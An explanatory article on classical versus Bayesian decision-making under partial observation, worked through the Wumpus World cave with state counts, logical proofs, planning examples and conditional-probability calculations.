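# Classical and Bayesian decision-making under partial observation

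## What an agent can and cannot tell from what it sees

Decision-making under partial observation means choosing what to do without seeing every part of the world that matters. A card player who sees only one of four hands faces this problem, as does a robot whose camera cannot see past the next corner. The agent (a person, program or machine that observes and then acts) observes some facts and can infer others, but its evidence so far leaves some questions open. A classical agent acts only on facts that its observations prove, while a Bayesian agent also considers the share of the remaining possibilities in which an option would turn out badly.

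Textbooks on artificial intelligence often introduce decision-making under partial observation with Wumpus World, a small game in which a wrong step is fatal and the clues are incomplete.

### The cave

The cave is a four-by-four grid of squares. The agent starts in the bottom left corner, [1,1], where a ladder leads out. Square [2,1] is to the right of the start and [1,2] is above it. One of the other squares holds a heap of gold. Some squares are bottomless pits, and an agent that steps into one dies. The agent cannot look into neighbouring squares. Its only clue is a breeze, which it feels in any square next to a pit. Temple University's course notes specify that "next to" means north, south, east or west, so a diagonal pit produces no breeze. The breeze feels the same regardless of how many neighbouring squares contain pits or which ones they are.

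*Logical agents*, a set of lecture notes that follows the standard textbook, puts the chance of a pit at 0.2 for each square other than [1,1]. This pit density gives a cave three pits on average. The agent scores +1,000 for the gold, −1,000 for dying and −1 for each action, so it loses little by wandering about. *Logical agents* awards the 1,000 points for finding the gold, while *More Logical Agents*, another set of teaching notes, awards them for leaving the cave with it. The second, stricter version applies from here on. The penalty for death is also a convention. *Knowledge-Based Agents*, a set of slides from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, sets it at 10,000 points, which gives an agent reason to refuse risks that the usual penalty might justify.

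The full game also contains the wumpus, a monster that eats anyone who enters its square and gives off a stench in the squares around it. The agent has a single arrow to kill it with, and in the University of Oslo's *INF5390-04 Logical Agents* it loses 10 points for using the arrow. All later examples leave out the wumpus, the stench and the arrow. A stench is much the same kind of clue as a breeze, so the monster would make every example longer without changing the problem.

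In the early 1970s Gregory Yob came across three computer games at the People's Computer Company, all of them hide-and-seek on the same 10 by 10 grid, and disliked the grid. His *Hunt the Wumpus* instead has caves at the corners of a dodecahedron, tunnels along its edges, and a monster whose smell reaches exactly one cave away. Perry and Sevil (2023) trace the research problem back to that game. According to Temple University, the computer scientist Michael Genesereth introduced Wumpus World itself, and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig then used it in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, from which most students know it. Unlike Yob's game, Wumpus World uses a square grid.

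### What the first two moves settle

A *state* is one way the world could be, described by every fact that matters to the problem. For questions about pits, a state of the cave is a list of which squares contain pits. Square [1,1] never contains one, and each of the other 15 squares may or may not, so there are 2^15 = 32,768 states. The list leaves out breezes because the pits determine where they occur. One of these states describes the actual cave, and it stays the same throughout the game.

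An *observation* is what the agent has seen so far, which it uses to rule out states. A *consistent state* is one that fits both the rules of the problem and the observation. A fact is *determined* if it has the same truth value in every consistent state, and *undetermined* otherwise. Let $C$ be the set of consistent states and $F$ the set of states in which some fact holds. The fact is determined to be true if $C$ lies wholly inside $F$, determined to be false if $C$ and $F$ don't overlap, and undetermined if $C$ lies only partly inside $F$.

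Suppose the agent feels no breeze in [1,1]. Then neither neighbouring square, [1,2] or [2,1], holds a pit. Ruling out the states with a pit in either square leaves 8,192, and the agent can safely step right to [2,1]. It feels a breeze there, and [1,1] is clear, so there must be a pit in [2,2], [3,1] or both. Ruling out the states in which both are clear leaves 6,144.

Square [1,2] is clear in all 6,144 consistent states, so this fact is determined, and the agent can rely on it without having visited the square. Of the two squares beyond the breeze, some consistent states have a pit only in [2,2], some only in [3,1], and some in both. The contents of each square are therefore undetermined, but it is determined that at least one of them holds a pit.

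*Logical agents* reaches the same conclusions from a much shorter list. It considers only the seven facts that bear on the question (pits in five squares, breezes in two). These allow 2^7 = 128 combinations, and three of them are consistent with the rules and the observations. Each of the three stands for 2,048 full states, because the 11 squares further off can hold pits in any pattern. Leaving those squares out shortens the list without changing what is determined about the squares near the start. An agent can also do without a list, because a proof from the rules gives the same answer for [1,2].

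Whether [2,2] holds a pit was settled before the agent arrived, but the agent's evidence leaves it undetermined. Being undetermined in this sense is different from being random. *Deconstructing Bayesian Inference* (2021), a blog post about prediction, calls something non-deterministic, in the sense common in computer science, if it can take more than one value given what is fixed so far, and calls a sequence random if no shorter description can capture it. A fact can therefore be undetermined for one agent and determined for another that has explored more of the same cave.

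### The blocked position

After the agent feels a breeze in [2,1], the only unvisited square it can prove safe is [1,2]. Going back through [1,1] to reach it loses a few points, but one observation there could show which of [1,3], [2,2] and [3,1] contain pits. If there is no breeze in [1,2], then its neighbours [1,3] and [2,2] contain no pits, so the breeze in [2,1] must come from a pit in [3,1].

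Careful deduction is not always enough, but it lets the agent succeed without taking a risk in the sample cave from *Logical agents* once the wumpus is removed. The pits are in [3,1], [3,3] and [4,4], and the gold is in [2,3]. The agent feels no breeze in [1,2], so it moves to [2,2]. It feels no breeze there either, concludes that [2,3] is clear, and finds the gold.

*Classical vs Bayesian Reasoning* (2021), a blog essay on knowledge and machine learning, changes one observation so that the agent also feels a breeze in [1,2], which results in the blocked position.

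| Row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **4** | | | | |
| **3** | pit? | | | |
| **2** | breeze | pit? | | |
| **1** | start, no breeze | breeze | pit? | |

The agent has visited the three squares in the bottom left corner. The three marked "pit?" are the only new squares it can step into from there. The empty cells are unvisited squares it has no clues about.

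The breeze in [1,2] comes from a pit in [1,3] or [2,2] or both, and the breeze in [2,1] comes from a pit in [2,2] or [3,1] or both. Of the eight ways to place pits in these three squares, five would produce both breezes. A pit in [2,2] accounts for both by itself, so [1,3] and [3,1] can each hold a pit or be clear, which gives four arrangements. If [2,2] is clear, [1,3] and [3,1] must both hold pits, which gives the fifth. Each of the three squares holds a pit in some of the five arrangements and is clear in others, so the agent cannot prove any of them safe or deadly.

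The agent still knows that at least one of the three squares holds a pit, and that if [2,2] is clear, both outer squares hold pits. But it has to choose a particular square to enter, and its evidence doesn't determine whether any particular one is safe. It has already visited every square it could prove safe, so it can learn more only by entering one that might hold a pit.

At a pit density of 0.2, about 15% of caves have this arrangement, with no breeze in [1,1] and a breeze in both of its neighbours. (Another 36% have a breeze in [1,1], so the agent cannot prove any first step safe.) In the textbook game, the agent can still go back to the ladder and leave without the gold, for a score slightly below zero. The essay considers the harsher case, in which the agent has to enter one of the three squares.

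### Two responses to an open fact

*Classical vs Bayesian Reasoning* argues that the two kinds of reasoner differ in what they do with undetermined facts, and that the rest of their disagreement follows from this. When the givens do not settle a question, the classical reasoner stops and asks for more givens or better definitions. The Bayesian reasoner carries on, treating the proportion of consistent states in which a fact holds as knowledge. In the blocked position, the classical agent has no grounds for telling the three squares apart, while the Bayesian agent counts states and concludes that [2,2] is the most dangerous.

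The essay is unsigned, but its author is almost certainly Daniel A. Abolafia. It appeared on danabo's blog, and the two maintainers of the published code for *Neural Program Synthesis with Priority Queue Training*, by Abolafia, Norouzi and Le (2018), used the handles danabo and mnorouzi.

The two agents agree on determined facts, because a fact that holds in every consistent state holds in 100% of them. Both therefore move into [1,2] after the first breeze, and in the sample cave, where a safe route to the gold can be proved, both can take it. The essay traces their disagreement to an earlier stage, when each reasoner sets up a problem. A classical reasoner looks for definitions that make the unknowns determined, while a Bayesian looks for definitions that make the probabilities feasible to compute. Either may simplify the world to do this.

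In the essay, "classical" refers to classical logic, the tradition from Aristotle through Frege to modern formal mathematics, in which every statement is either true or false and the aim is to establish which. Statisticians often use the same word for frequentist methods, which treat a probability as the long-run frequency of an outcome over repeated trials. Frequentists and Bayesians both calculate probabilities but disagree about what they mean, whereas the classical agent in the cave does not use probabilities.

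The other word is "model", which logicians and machine-learning researchers use differently. A logician's model of a sentence is a single state, one way of filling in all the facts that makes the sentence true. Calling it a "state" avoids confusion with the machine-learning sense, in which a model is the whole mapping from states to observations. The essay writes this mapping as a function $f : \Omega \to X$, which assigns to each state in the set $\Omega$ the observations it would produce in the set $X$. The consistent states are the ones that $f$ maps to what the agent has seen. After two moves in the pit-only cave, a logician would therefore count 6,144 models of the evidence, while a machine-learning researcher would count one model with 6,144 states still possible.

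The essay ends by proposing to treat the step from counting states to claiming knowledge as an axiom. Bayesian epistemology would then be classical epistemology with one added premise, which the author compares to Euclid's fifth postulate, since geometers can keep or drop that postulate and have a consistent geometry either way. The comparison is helpful for knowledge, but it is less clear that it covers action. The author also goes too far in calling it a core tenet of classical logic that a rational agent will not base decisions on an undetermined fact. Logic separates determined facts from undetermined ones, but it has no theorem about whether to step, wait or leave when the relevant fact is undetermined. Refusing to act on undetermined facts is a rule of conduct that a classical agent has to adopt in addition to its logic.

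## The classical rule: act only on what is proved

A classical agent adds a rule for acting to its logic: it takes a step that could be fatal only if it can prove that the step is safe. Most of the agent's behaviour in the cave depends on how it looks for proofs and what it does when it can't find one.

### The cycle

A classical agent keeps a *knowledge base*, a list of sentences that it takes to be true. The list starts with the rules of the game. On every turn, the agent adds what it has just observed and checks, for each unvisited square it can reach, whether it can prove from the list that the square has no pits. It moves to a square that passes this check and repeats the process. *Logical agents* reduces this to two operations, "tell" (add a sentence) and "ask" (query the list). The agent also records each action in the list, because its position depends on its past moves.

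The computer scientist Michael Thielscher wrote a working agent of this kind, described in *A FLUX Agent for the Wumpus World*. The agent records the squares it has visited, the directions it has yet to try from each, and the path back to the ladder. In one sample cave, it goes up to [1,2], senses a breeze, and cannot prove either [1,3] or [2,2] safe, so it walks back to the start and tries [2,1]. There is no breeze there, so [2,2] must be clear, and the agent moves into it. By the time it reaches the gold, it has located three of the four pits, and parts of the cave are still unknown.

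### Two ways to find a proof

*Classical vs Bayesian Reasoning* gives the agent five premises for the position after its first move. In these premises, $P_{x,y}$ means "there is a pit in [x,y]" and $B_{x,y}$ means "there is a breeze in [x,y]". The symbol ¬ means "not", ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and", ⇒ means "if … then", and ⇔ means "if and only if".

- R1: $\neg P_{1,1}$
- R2: $B_{1,1} \Leftrightarrow (P_{1,2} \lor P_{2,1})$
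- R3: $B_{2,1} \Leftrightarrow (P_{1,1} \lor P_{2,2} \lor P_{3,1})$
- R4: $\neg B_{1,1}$
- R5: $B_{2,1}$

The first three are rules of the game, and the last two are observations.

These premises *entail* a fact if it holds in every state consistent with them. The most direct way to test this is to check all of those states. Weeger (2025), in *Knowledge & Inference*, checks the three that remain of the original 128 combinations and finds that none has a pit in [1,2] and two have a pit in [2,2].

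A program can do the same by setting the facts to true or false one at a time until it has a complete combination. It skips any combination that breaks a premise and tests the conclusion in the rest. A single failure is enough to reject the conclusion. But each extra fact doubles the number of combinations. The essay describes each cave by 64 facts, four for each square, so a full check would run through $2^{64}$ combinations, about 18 billion billion.

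The other way is to chain inference rules, each of which turns true sentences into another true sentence. Here is the proof that [1,2] has no pit:

| Line | Sentence | How it follows |
|---|---|---|
| R6 | $(B_{1,1} \Rightarrow (P_{1,2} \lor P_{2,1})) \land ((P_{1,2} \lor P_{2,1}) \Rightarrow B_{1,1})$ | Split the "if and only if" in R2 into its two directions |
| R7 | $(P_{1,2} \lor P_{2,1}) \Rightarrow B_{1,1}$ | Keep the second half of R6 |
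| R8 | $\neg B_{1,1} \Rightarrow \neg(P_{1,2} \lor P_{2,1})$ | Contraposition: "if A then B" becomes "if not B then not A" |
| R9 | $\neg(P_{1,2} \lor P_{2,1})$ | Combine R8 with R4 (modus ponens) |
| R10 | $\neg P_{1,2} \land \neg P_{2,1}$ | De Morgan's rule: "not (A or B)" becomes "not A and not B" |
| R11 | $\neg P_{1,2}$ | Keep the first half of R10 |

No breeze in [1,1] means no pit in either neighbour, which is why the agent could step into [2,1].

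The proof uses only R2 and R4, so it would be just as short in a cave with a thousand squares, whereas the list of combinations would be too long to check. Automated provers often reach the same result by adding the negation of the conclusion, here a pit in [1,2], to the premises and looking for a contradiction. With R2, the assumed pit implies a breeze in [1,1], which contradicts R4.

The most the agent can prove about [2,2] is $P_{2,2} \lor P_{3,1}$, which follows from R1, R3 and R5. Two states consistent with what the agent knows, one where $P_{2,2}$ is true and one where it is false, show that neither $P_{2,2}$ nor $\neg P_{2,2}$ can be proved. A long search that finds no proof isn't enough to show this.

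### What the rule guarantees

An inference procedure is *sound* if it derives only what the premises entail. If the agent's procedure is sound and the premises are true of the cave, the agent never enters a fatal square.

The actual state is always consistent with true premises. A square proved clear from those premises is clear in every state consistent with them, including the actual one. Each new observation is also true, so the same argument shows that every later step is safe until the game ends. *More Logical Agents* states the general result that whatever a sound procedure derives from a true knowledge base is true in the real world.

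The reasoning uses no probabilities, so the guarantee holds at any pit density, even if an enemy placed the pits. New observations cannot undo it, because adding a sentence to the list never removes a conclusion that already followed. Since the pits don't move, a square that the agent has proved safe stays safe, and the agent can cross it for the rest of the game.

The procedure can be safe without being *complete*, that is, without finding every proof there is. An agent that misses some proofs will turn back from squares it could have entered, so it may fail to reach the gold, but it won't die as a result. The rule guarantees only survival, and an agent can follow it perfectly without ever leaving [1,1]. The guarantee no longer holds if a premise is false, such as a reading from a faulty breeze sensor.

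### When the agent can prove nothing

Failing to prove a square safe is different from proving it deadly, but the rule keeps the agent out in both cases. (A looser rule would let it enter any square that it cannot prove deadly. That rule offers no protection in the blocked position, where it would admit the agent to all three squares.)

The agent first gathers more observations from squares it can prove safe. After it detects a breeze in [2,1], the only guaranteed safe move is back to [1,1], according to the lecture slides *Introduction to Logical Agents*. When the agent has no more squares to visit that it can prove safe, it can leave. Thielscher's program retraces its path to the ladder and climbs out, often without the gold. If there is no exit, the agent can only stop where it is.

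In the blocked position, the agent cannot prove that [1,3], [2,2] or [3,1] is safe, so under the rule it must stay out of all three. Comparing the squares state by state doesn't help either. The agent could prefer one square to another without using any numbers if the first were safe in every state where the second is safe, and in some others too. [1,3] fails this test against [2,2] because it holds a pit whenever [2,2] is clear. [1,3] and [3,1] fail it against each other because each is safe in some state where the other holds a pit.

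*Introduction to Logical Agents* also lists this position, noting that no action is safe and that [2,2] is the most likely place for a pit, assuming pits are uniformly distributed. The classical agent cannot use this assumption, because a pit density of 0.2 does not rule out any state and so cannot contribute to a proof. If the agent has to enter one of the three squares, the rule gives no basis for choosing among them.

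### Knowledge of preconditions

The cave rule is a case of a general result about machines that observe only part of the system they belong to. *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (Moses, 2016) calls this result the *knowledge of preconditions* principle. If a condition must be true whenever an agent takes some action, the agent must know it is true whenever it takes that action.

In the technical sense used here, an agent knows a fact if the fact holds in every possible situation that would leave the agent with the same information. This is also what "determined" means in the cave. The definition doesn't require a mind, so even the switch of a bedside lamp can know things.

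One of Moses's examples has four machines in a row, each holding a number. The first must print the largest of the four and nothing else. It holds 75 and receives a message that its neighbour holds 100. Printing 100 would be correct if that is the largest number, but the third machine might hold 150, and the first could have received the same message in that case. So it has to wait until it can exclude larger numbers. Another example is a cash machine that may pay only customers with good credit. When it loses its connection to the bank, it turns away Alice, who has plenty of money, because it cannot tell her apart from a customer who has none.

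The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the agent takes the action in some situation without knowing that the condition holds. Then, by the definition of knowledge, the condition is false in another possible situation where the agent has the same information. The agent acts on its information, so it takes the action there too. But then the condition does not always hold when the agent acts, which contradicts the starting assumption. In the cave, if an agent steps into [2,2] without proof that it is safe, there is a possible cave in which it has felt the same breezes, takes the same step and dies.

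Moses's theorem requires what he calls a *conscious action*, meaning that the agent's own information completely determines whether it performs the action. If a guard stopped the agent at the edge of every pit, the agent could stay alive without knowing where the pits are, because it would be relying on the guard's knowledge.

The principle also depends on the requirement being absolute. An agent that must *never* enter a pit has to act on proof, but the principle doesn't show that anyone should demand "never". *Probably Approximately Knowing* (Zamir and Moses, 2020) examines what happens when the condition need only hold with high probability. In its example, Alice wants Bob to fire in at least 95% of the cases in which she does. She sends him two messages, each with a 10% chance of getting lost, and he fires if at least one arrives. He also sends back "yes" or "no" to tell her whether he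 will fire, but Alice fires whatever she hears. The plan meets the target, since Bob fires in 99% of the cases in which Alice does. Yet in 0.9% of cases Alice has received a "no" and fires while certain that Bob will not.

An agent with a probabilistic target can sometimes act against its own evidence, but not often. Under an independence condition that holds in most practical cases, Zamir and Moses prove that the agent's *average* degree of belief in the condition when it acts equals the probability that the condition holds then. They also show that if this probability is $1-\varepsilon^2$, the agent's belief is at least $1-\varepsilon$ in at least a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of the cases where it acts. For a probability of 99%, $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, so the agent must be at least 90% confident at least 90% of the time when it acts. As the tolerated failure rate falls to zero, both figures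 rise to 100%, and the agent must again act only on what is proved.

### Plans that work from every starting state

The classical rule also has a counterpart in planning, where a program chooses a series of actions in advance. Planners call the set of consistent states a *belief state*, although it contains no degrees of belief. Cimatti and Roveri (2011), in *Conformant Planning via Symbolic Model Checking*, allow an action only if its preconditions hold in every state of that set. They call plans that break this rule "reckless", and give the example of someone who starts to repair an electrical device without being sure that the power is off.

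A *conformant* plan is a fixed sequence of actions that reaches the goal from every possible starting state, with no observations along the way. In Cimatti and Roveri's example, one of two packages contains an armed bomb. Dunking that package in a toilet makes the bomb harmless, but any dunking may clog the toilet, and a clogged toilet is useless until someone flushes it. The agent doesn't know which package holds the bomb or whether the toilet is clogged to begin with. Five actions solve the problem:

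| Action | States still possible | What is now certain |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | 4 | The bomb is armed |
| Flush | 2 | The toilet is clear |
| Dunk package 1 | 4 | The bomb is harmless if it was in package 1 |
| Flush | 2 | The toilet is clear again |
| Dunk package 2 | 4 | The bomb is harmless |
| Flush | 2 | The bomb is harmless and the toilet is clear |

The agent never finds out which package held the bomb, but it can still prove that the plan works because the plan handles both cases.

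*Compiling Uncertainty Away in Conformant Planning Problems with Bounded Width* (Palacios and Geffner, 2014) presents a method for turning such puzzles into ordinary planning problems. The simplest version replaces each precondition $L$ with $KL$, "the agent knows $L$", which applies Moses's principle as a rewriting rule. This version is sound but incomplete. Suppose that $p$ or $q$ is true at the start, and that some action makes $q$ true if $p$ is. After the action, $q$ is certain, since it was either true already or has just become true. But the simple version tracks each fact separately, and because neither $Kp$ nor $Kq$ holds at the start, it misses the plan. The full method adds reasoning by cases to find plans like this one.

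If the agent can make observations as it acts, it can use a *contingent* plan, a tree that branches on what it observes. The tree must reach the goal from every possible starting state, but different states may lead down different branches. *Replanning in Domains with Partial Information and Sensing Actions* (Brafman and Shani, 2014) uses a four-by-four grid with monsters in place of pits and a stench in place of the breeze. The agent must get from [1,1] to [4,4]. One monster is in [2,3] or [3,2] and another is in [3,4] or [4,3], so there are four possible states. The agent can enter only safe squares.

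In one plan that works, the agent first goes up to [1,3]. That square touches [2,3] but none of the other three suspect squares, so the presence or absence of a stench there locates the first monster. If there is no stench, [2,3] is clear, and the agent goes on to [2,4], where a stench can now come only from [3,4]. If it smells nothing there, it walks through [3,4] to the goal. If it smells a monster, it goes round through [2,3], [3,3] and [4,3]. If there is a stench in [1,3], the agent instead crosses to [4,2] and follows the mirror image of the same route. All four branches reach [4,4], and the agent enters only squares it has proved safe.

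Complete trees grow too fast for larger problems. Brafman and Shani's program therefore picks one possible state, plans as if its observations will match that state, and replans when an observation does not match. The guess affects only the planning, since the program still checks before each action that the action's preconditions hold in every state that remains possible. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) starts from contingent planning for robots that do maintenance and transport work on the Moon, and describes the same cycle of assuming, acting and replanning.

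Planning of this kind is stricter than the classical agent's rule because it requires proof of success as well as safety. According to *Logical agents*, the gold is in a pit or surrounded by pits in about 21% of Wumpus World caves. The agent cannot rule out those caves at the start, so no plan is certain to bring out the gold, and a planner with that goal would report failure before the first step. The classical agent needs to prove only that its next step is safe, so it can explore the cave and take the gold if it finds a safe route.

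## The Bayesian rule: act on the share of possible states

A Bayesian agent starts from the same consistent states as a classical agent, but it also gives each state a weight. To judge a square, it adds up the weights of the consistent states in which that square holds a pit, then divides by the total weight of all consistent states. The result is the weighted share of states in which stepping there would be fatal. In the blocked position, the classical agent cannot tell [1,3], [2,2] and [3,1] apart, but their shares differ clearly.

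### Three pits in thirteen squares

The count is easiest when the agent knows how many pits there are. *Classical vs Bayesian Reasoning* supposes exactly three and gives every state the same weight, which makes a share a plain count. The agent has stood in three squares without falling, so the pits lie among the other 13. There are $\binom{13}{3} = 286$ ways to place them, where $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ squares out of $n$. Only 76 of the 286 produce both breezes:

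| [1,3] | [2,2] | [3,1] | Pits left for the ten distant squares | Number of states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clear | pit | clear | 2 | $\binom{10}{2} = 45$ |
| pit | clear | pit | 1 | $\binom{10}{1} = 10$ |
| pit | pit | clear | 1 | $\binom{10}{1} = 10$ |
| clear | pit | pit | 1 | $\binom{10}{1} = 10$ |
| pit | pit | pit | 0 | $\binom{10}{0} = 1$ |

Square [2,2] holds a pit in 45 + 10 + 10 + 1 = 66 of the 76 states, or about 87%. Square [1,3] holds one in 10 + 10 + 1 = 21 of them, or about 28%, and [3,1] has the same share by symmetry. (The three shares add up to more than 100% because some caves have pits in two or three of these squares.)

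The middle square, [2,2], is the worst choice because a single pit there explains both breezes. The other two pits can then be anywhere in the remaining 12 squares, which allows 66 arrangements. If [2,2] is clear, both outer squares must contain pits, which leaves only ten possible squares for the third.

The top row of the table stands for 45 caves and the bottom row for one, so the probabilities have to come from counting states, not rows. Counting rows would wrongly give an 80% chance of a pit in [2,2] (four of the five rows) and a 60% chance of one in [1,3] (three of the five).

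### Pits placed independently

In the textbook game, squares hold pits independently of one another at a density of 0.2. The number of pits therefore varies, and some states are more probable than others and should weigh more. A state with $n$ pits has weight $0.2^n \times 0.8^{15-n}$. Each extra pit replaces a factor of 0.8 with a factor of 0.2, which makes the state a quarter as heavy. (Chiarandini, in *Lecture 4 Uncertainty*, has 16 in place of 15 because the formula there includes the starting square. The additional 0.8 is common to all consistent states, so it doesn't affect any share.)

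Laplace's *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation, 1902) covers both equally and unequally possible cases. If all cases are equally possible, the probability of an event is the number of cases in which it happens divided by the total number of cases. If they are not, each case needs its own weight, and the probability is the sum of the weights of the cases in which the event happens. In Laplace's example, a player throws a coin up to twice, hoping for heads, and stops if the first throw is heads. The game can end with heads, with tails and then heads, or with tails twice. D'Alembert treated these as three equal cases and got a probability of 2/3 for heads. But heads on the first throw has weight 1/2 and the other two endings have weight 1/4 each, so the correct probability is 3/4.

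The weights for the blocked position come from multiplying 0.2 for each pit and 0.8 for each clear square:

| [1,3] | [2,2] | [3,1] | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| clear | pit | clear | 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128 |
| pit | clear | pit | 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.032 |
| pit | pit | clear | 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032 |
| clear | pit | pit | 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.032 |
| pit | pit | pit | 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008 |

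The total is 0.232. The rows with a pit in [2,2] add up to 0.200, so their share is 0.200 / 0.232, or about 0.86. The rows with a pit in [1,3] add up to 0.072, so their share is 0.072 / 0.232, or about 0.31. The share for [3,1] is the same.

*Details of the wumpus world calculations* reaches 0.31 slightly differently. It first assumes a pit in [1,3] and goes through the four ways to fill [2,2] and [3,1], multiplying the weight of each by 1 if it would produce both breezes and by 0 if not. The products sum to 0.36, and the pit in [1,3] contributes a factor of 0.2, for a total of 0.072. With [1,3] clear, the products sum to 0.20 and the factor is 0.8, for a total of 0.16. The share is then 0.072 / (0.072 + 0.16). Visser (2011) describes the factor of 1 or 0 as a filter in an exam question on this position in *Probabilistic Robotics, BAIPR6, Fall 2011*. The breezes enter the calculation only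 through this filter, which is equivalent to the classical agent's check for consistency. The Bayesian agent then adds up the weights of the states that remain.

The same exam question includes a variant in which a fifth of the 15 squares other than [1,1] hold pits. That makes exactly three pits, which gives the same 76 states counted earlier. Visser asks whether the squares are still independent. They are not, because if one square holds a pit, only two pits remain for the other 14 squares, and the chance of a pit in any one of them falls from 20% to about 14%. Both versions have three pits on average, and their answers for the blocked position are close: 87% and 28% in the variant, and 86% and 31% in the textbook version. All later examples use the textbook version, with a pit density of 0.2.

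### Why the distant squares cancel

The five weights in the textbook version leave out the ten distant squares, although each row stands for $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ full states. *The Wumpus World* (2020), a teaching handout, derives this shortcut line by line.

The derivation depends on two facts. First, the breezes in the visited squares depend only on adjacent squares, so a pit further away cannot change whether a state passes the filter. Second, the squares are independent, so the weight of a full state is the product of one factor for the three nearby squares, one for the ten distant squares, and one for the visited squares. The factor for the visited squares is the same in every row, so it cancels in the division. Within each row, the distant factors of the 1,024 states add up to 1, because those states cover every way of filling the distant squares. Each row's total is therefore proportional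 to its nearby factor.

With exactly three pits, the breezes still depend only on nearby squares, but the weights no longer split into two parts, because every pit near the start leaves one fewer for the rest of the cave. The distant squares can be filled in 45 ways if they hold two pits, ten ways if they hold one, and one way if they hold none, so they affect the shares even though the agent has no clues about them.

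Suppose someone tells the agent that [3,4] and [4,4] both hold pits. If the cave has exactly three pits, the one remaining pit must cause both breezes, and the agent can prove it is in [2,2]. In the textbook game, the shares would stay at 0.86 and 0.31 after the same news.

### The share as a ratio

The same calculation works for any fact and any observation. As before, let $C$ be the set of consistent states and $F$ the set of states in which the fact holds, and let $w(s)$ be the weight of state $s$ before any observation. Then

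$$\text{share of } F = \frac{\sum_{s \in C \cap F} w(s)}{\sum_{s \in C} w(s)}.$$

The top of the fraction adds up the consistent states in which the fact holds, and the bottom adds up all consistent states. If all weights are equal, they cancel, and the share is the number of states in $C \cap F$ divided by the number in $C$. If the weights add up to 1 over all states, they are probabilities, and the formula is the standard definition of *conditional probability*, the probability of one thing given another:

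$$P(F \mid C) = \frac{P(F \cap C)}{P(C)}, \quad \text{provided } P(C) \neq 0.$$

The condition rules out division by zero, which would occur if the agent observed something to which it had given no weight at all.

"Given" here means that the observation is everything relevant the agent knows. Chiarandini uses the example of a patient who has a cavity with probability 0.8, given a toothache. Once a dentist has found the cavity, the probability is 1, even though the patient still has a toothache. Likewise, the 0.86 for [2,2] depends on the agent's evidence and is not a property of the square itself.

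An agent can also use statistics without giving states different weights. In *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief*, Bacchus, Halpern and colleagues (1996) consider a doctor who knows that about 80% of patients with jaundice have hepatitis, and that a patient named Eric has jaundice. Their method starts with every possible world, rules out those that conflict with what the doctor knows, and calculates the fraction of the rest in which Eric has hepatitis. That fraction is about 0.8, because about 80% of the patients with jaundice have hepatitis in each remaining world, and the doctor knows nothing that distinguishes Eric from the others. All worlds count equally and the 80% is used to rule some out, whereas the pit density in the textbook cave is used to set the weights and rules out no state. The formula works with either approach but does not determine which weights are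 right.

### When a new observation arrives

After each observation, the agent can update its existing weights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes the standard update, called *conditionalization*, in two steps. The agent sets the weight of every state that conflicts with the new observation to zero, then multiplies the remaining weights by a common factor so that they add up to 1 again.

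Suppose the agent in the blocked position steps into [1,3] and survives. This rules out the three table rows that have a pit in [1,3] and leaves two, with weights 0.128 (a pit only in [2,2]) and 0.032 (pits in [2,2] and [3,1]). Dividing each weight by their sum, 0.160, gives 0.8 and 0.2. Both remaining rows have a pit in [2,2], so its share is now 1. Only the second of these rows has a pit in [3,1], so its share is 0.2.

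After the step, the heavier row is still four times as heavy as the lighter one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an intuitive reason to preserve such ratios is that the new observation is true in both cases, so it gives the agent no grounds for favouring either.

Here are the shares for a pit in each square over the whole sequence:

| Latest observation | [1,3] | [2,2] | [3,1] |
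|---|---|---|---|
| No breeze in [1,1] | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Breeze in [2,1] | 20% | 56% | 56% |
| Breeze in [1,2] | 31% | 86% | 31% |
| Agent survives in [1,3] | 0% | 100% | 20% |

The share for [3,1] falls from 56% to 31% when the agent feels a breeze in [1,2], although [1,2] is not next to [3,1]. The new breeze makes a pit in [2,2] more likely. Such a pit would also explain the earlier breeze in [2,1], so the agent has less reason to suspect [3,1]. Once the agent knows that [2,2] holds a pit, the breeze in [2,1] is no longer evidence about [3,1], whose share returns to the original 20%.

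The order of the observations does not affect the final shares. An agent that visited [1,2] before [2,1] would have different shares after the first breeze but the same shares after the second, because both orders eliminate the same states.

Laplace describes a similar sequence with three urns, one containing only black balls and two containing only white. Someone who doesn't know which is which gives a ball from urn C a 1/3 chance of being black. They raise that chance to 1/2 when they learn that A contains white balls, and to 1 when they learn that B does too.

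### Proof at the ends of the scale

When the agent survives in [1,3], the share for [2,2] reaches 100%. A classical agent could also prove that [2,2] holds a pit, because [1,2] has a breeze and its other neighbours, [1,1] and [1,3], are clear. The two methods always agree on what is certain if every consistent state has a positive weight.

The share is 1 exactly when the evidence proves the fact, meaning that the fact holds in every consistent state. If the fact fails in even one consistent state, that state's weight counts in the denominator but not the numerator, so the share is less than 1. The share is 0 exactly when the evidence refutes the fact, because a single consistent state in which the fact held would make the numerator positive.

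Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* defines the probability that one proposition gives to another as the number of cases in which both are true divided by the number in which the first is true. "At least one of [2,2] and [3,1] holds a pit" is true in three of the four ways to fill those squares, and [2,2] holds a pit in two of those three, so the first proposition gives the second a probability of 2/3. (The agent's share at that point in the textbook game is 56% because states with fewer pits get more weight.) If the second proposition follows logically from the first, the ratio is 1, and Wittgenstein concludes that "the certainty of logical conclusion is a limiting case of probability". Laplace also sets certainty equal to 1, but adds that having a rigorous proof may be an essentially different state of mind from seeing a small remaining chance of error.

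The positive-weight condition is necessary here. An agent that gave no weight to caves with pits in both outer squares and none in [2,2] would calculate a 100% share for [2,2] in the blocked position, even though the breezes do not prove that it holds a pit. The textbook cave meets the condition because a pit density of 0.2 gives every possible arrangement some weight.

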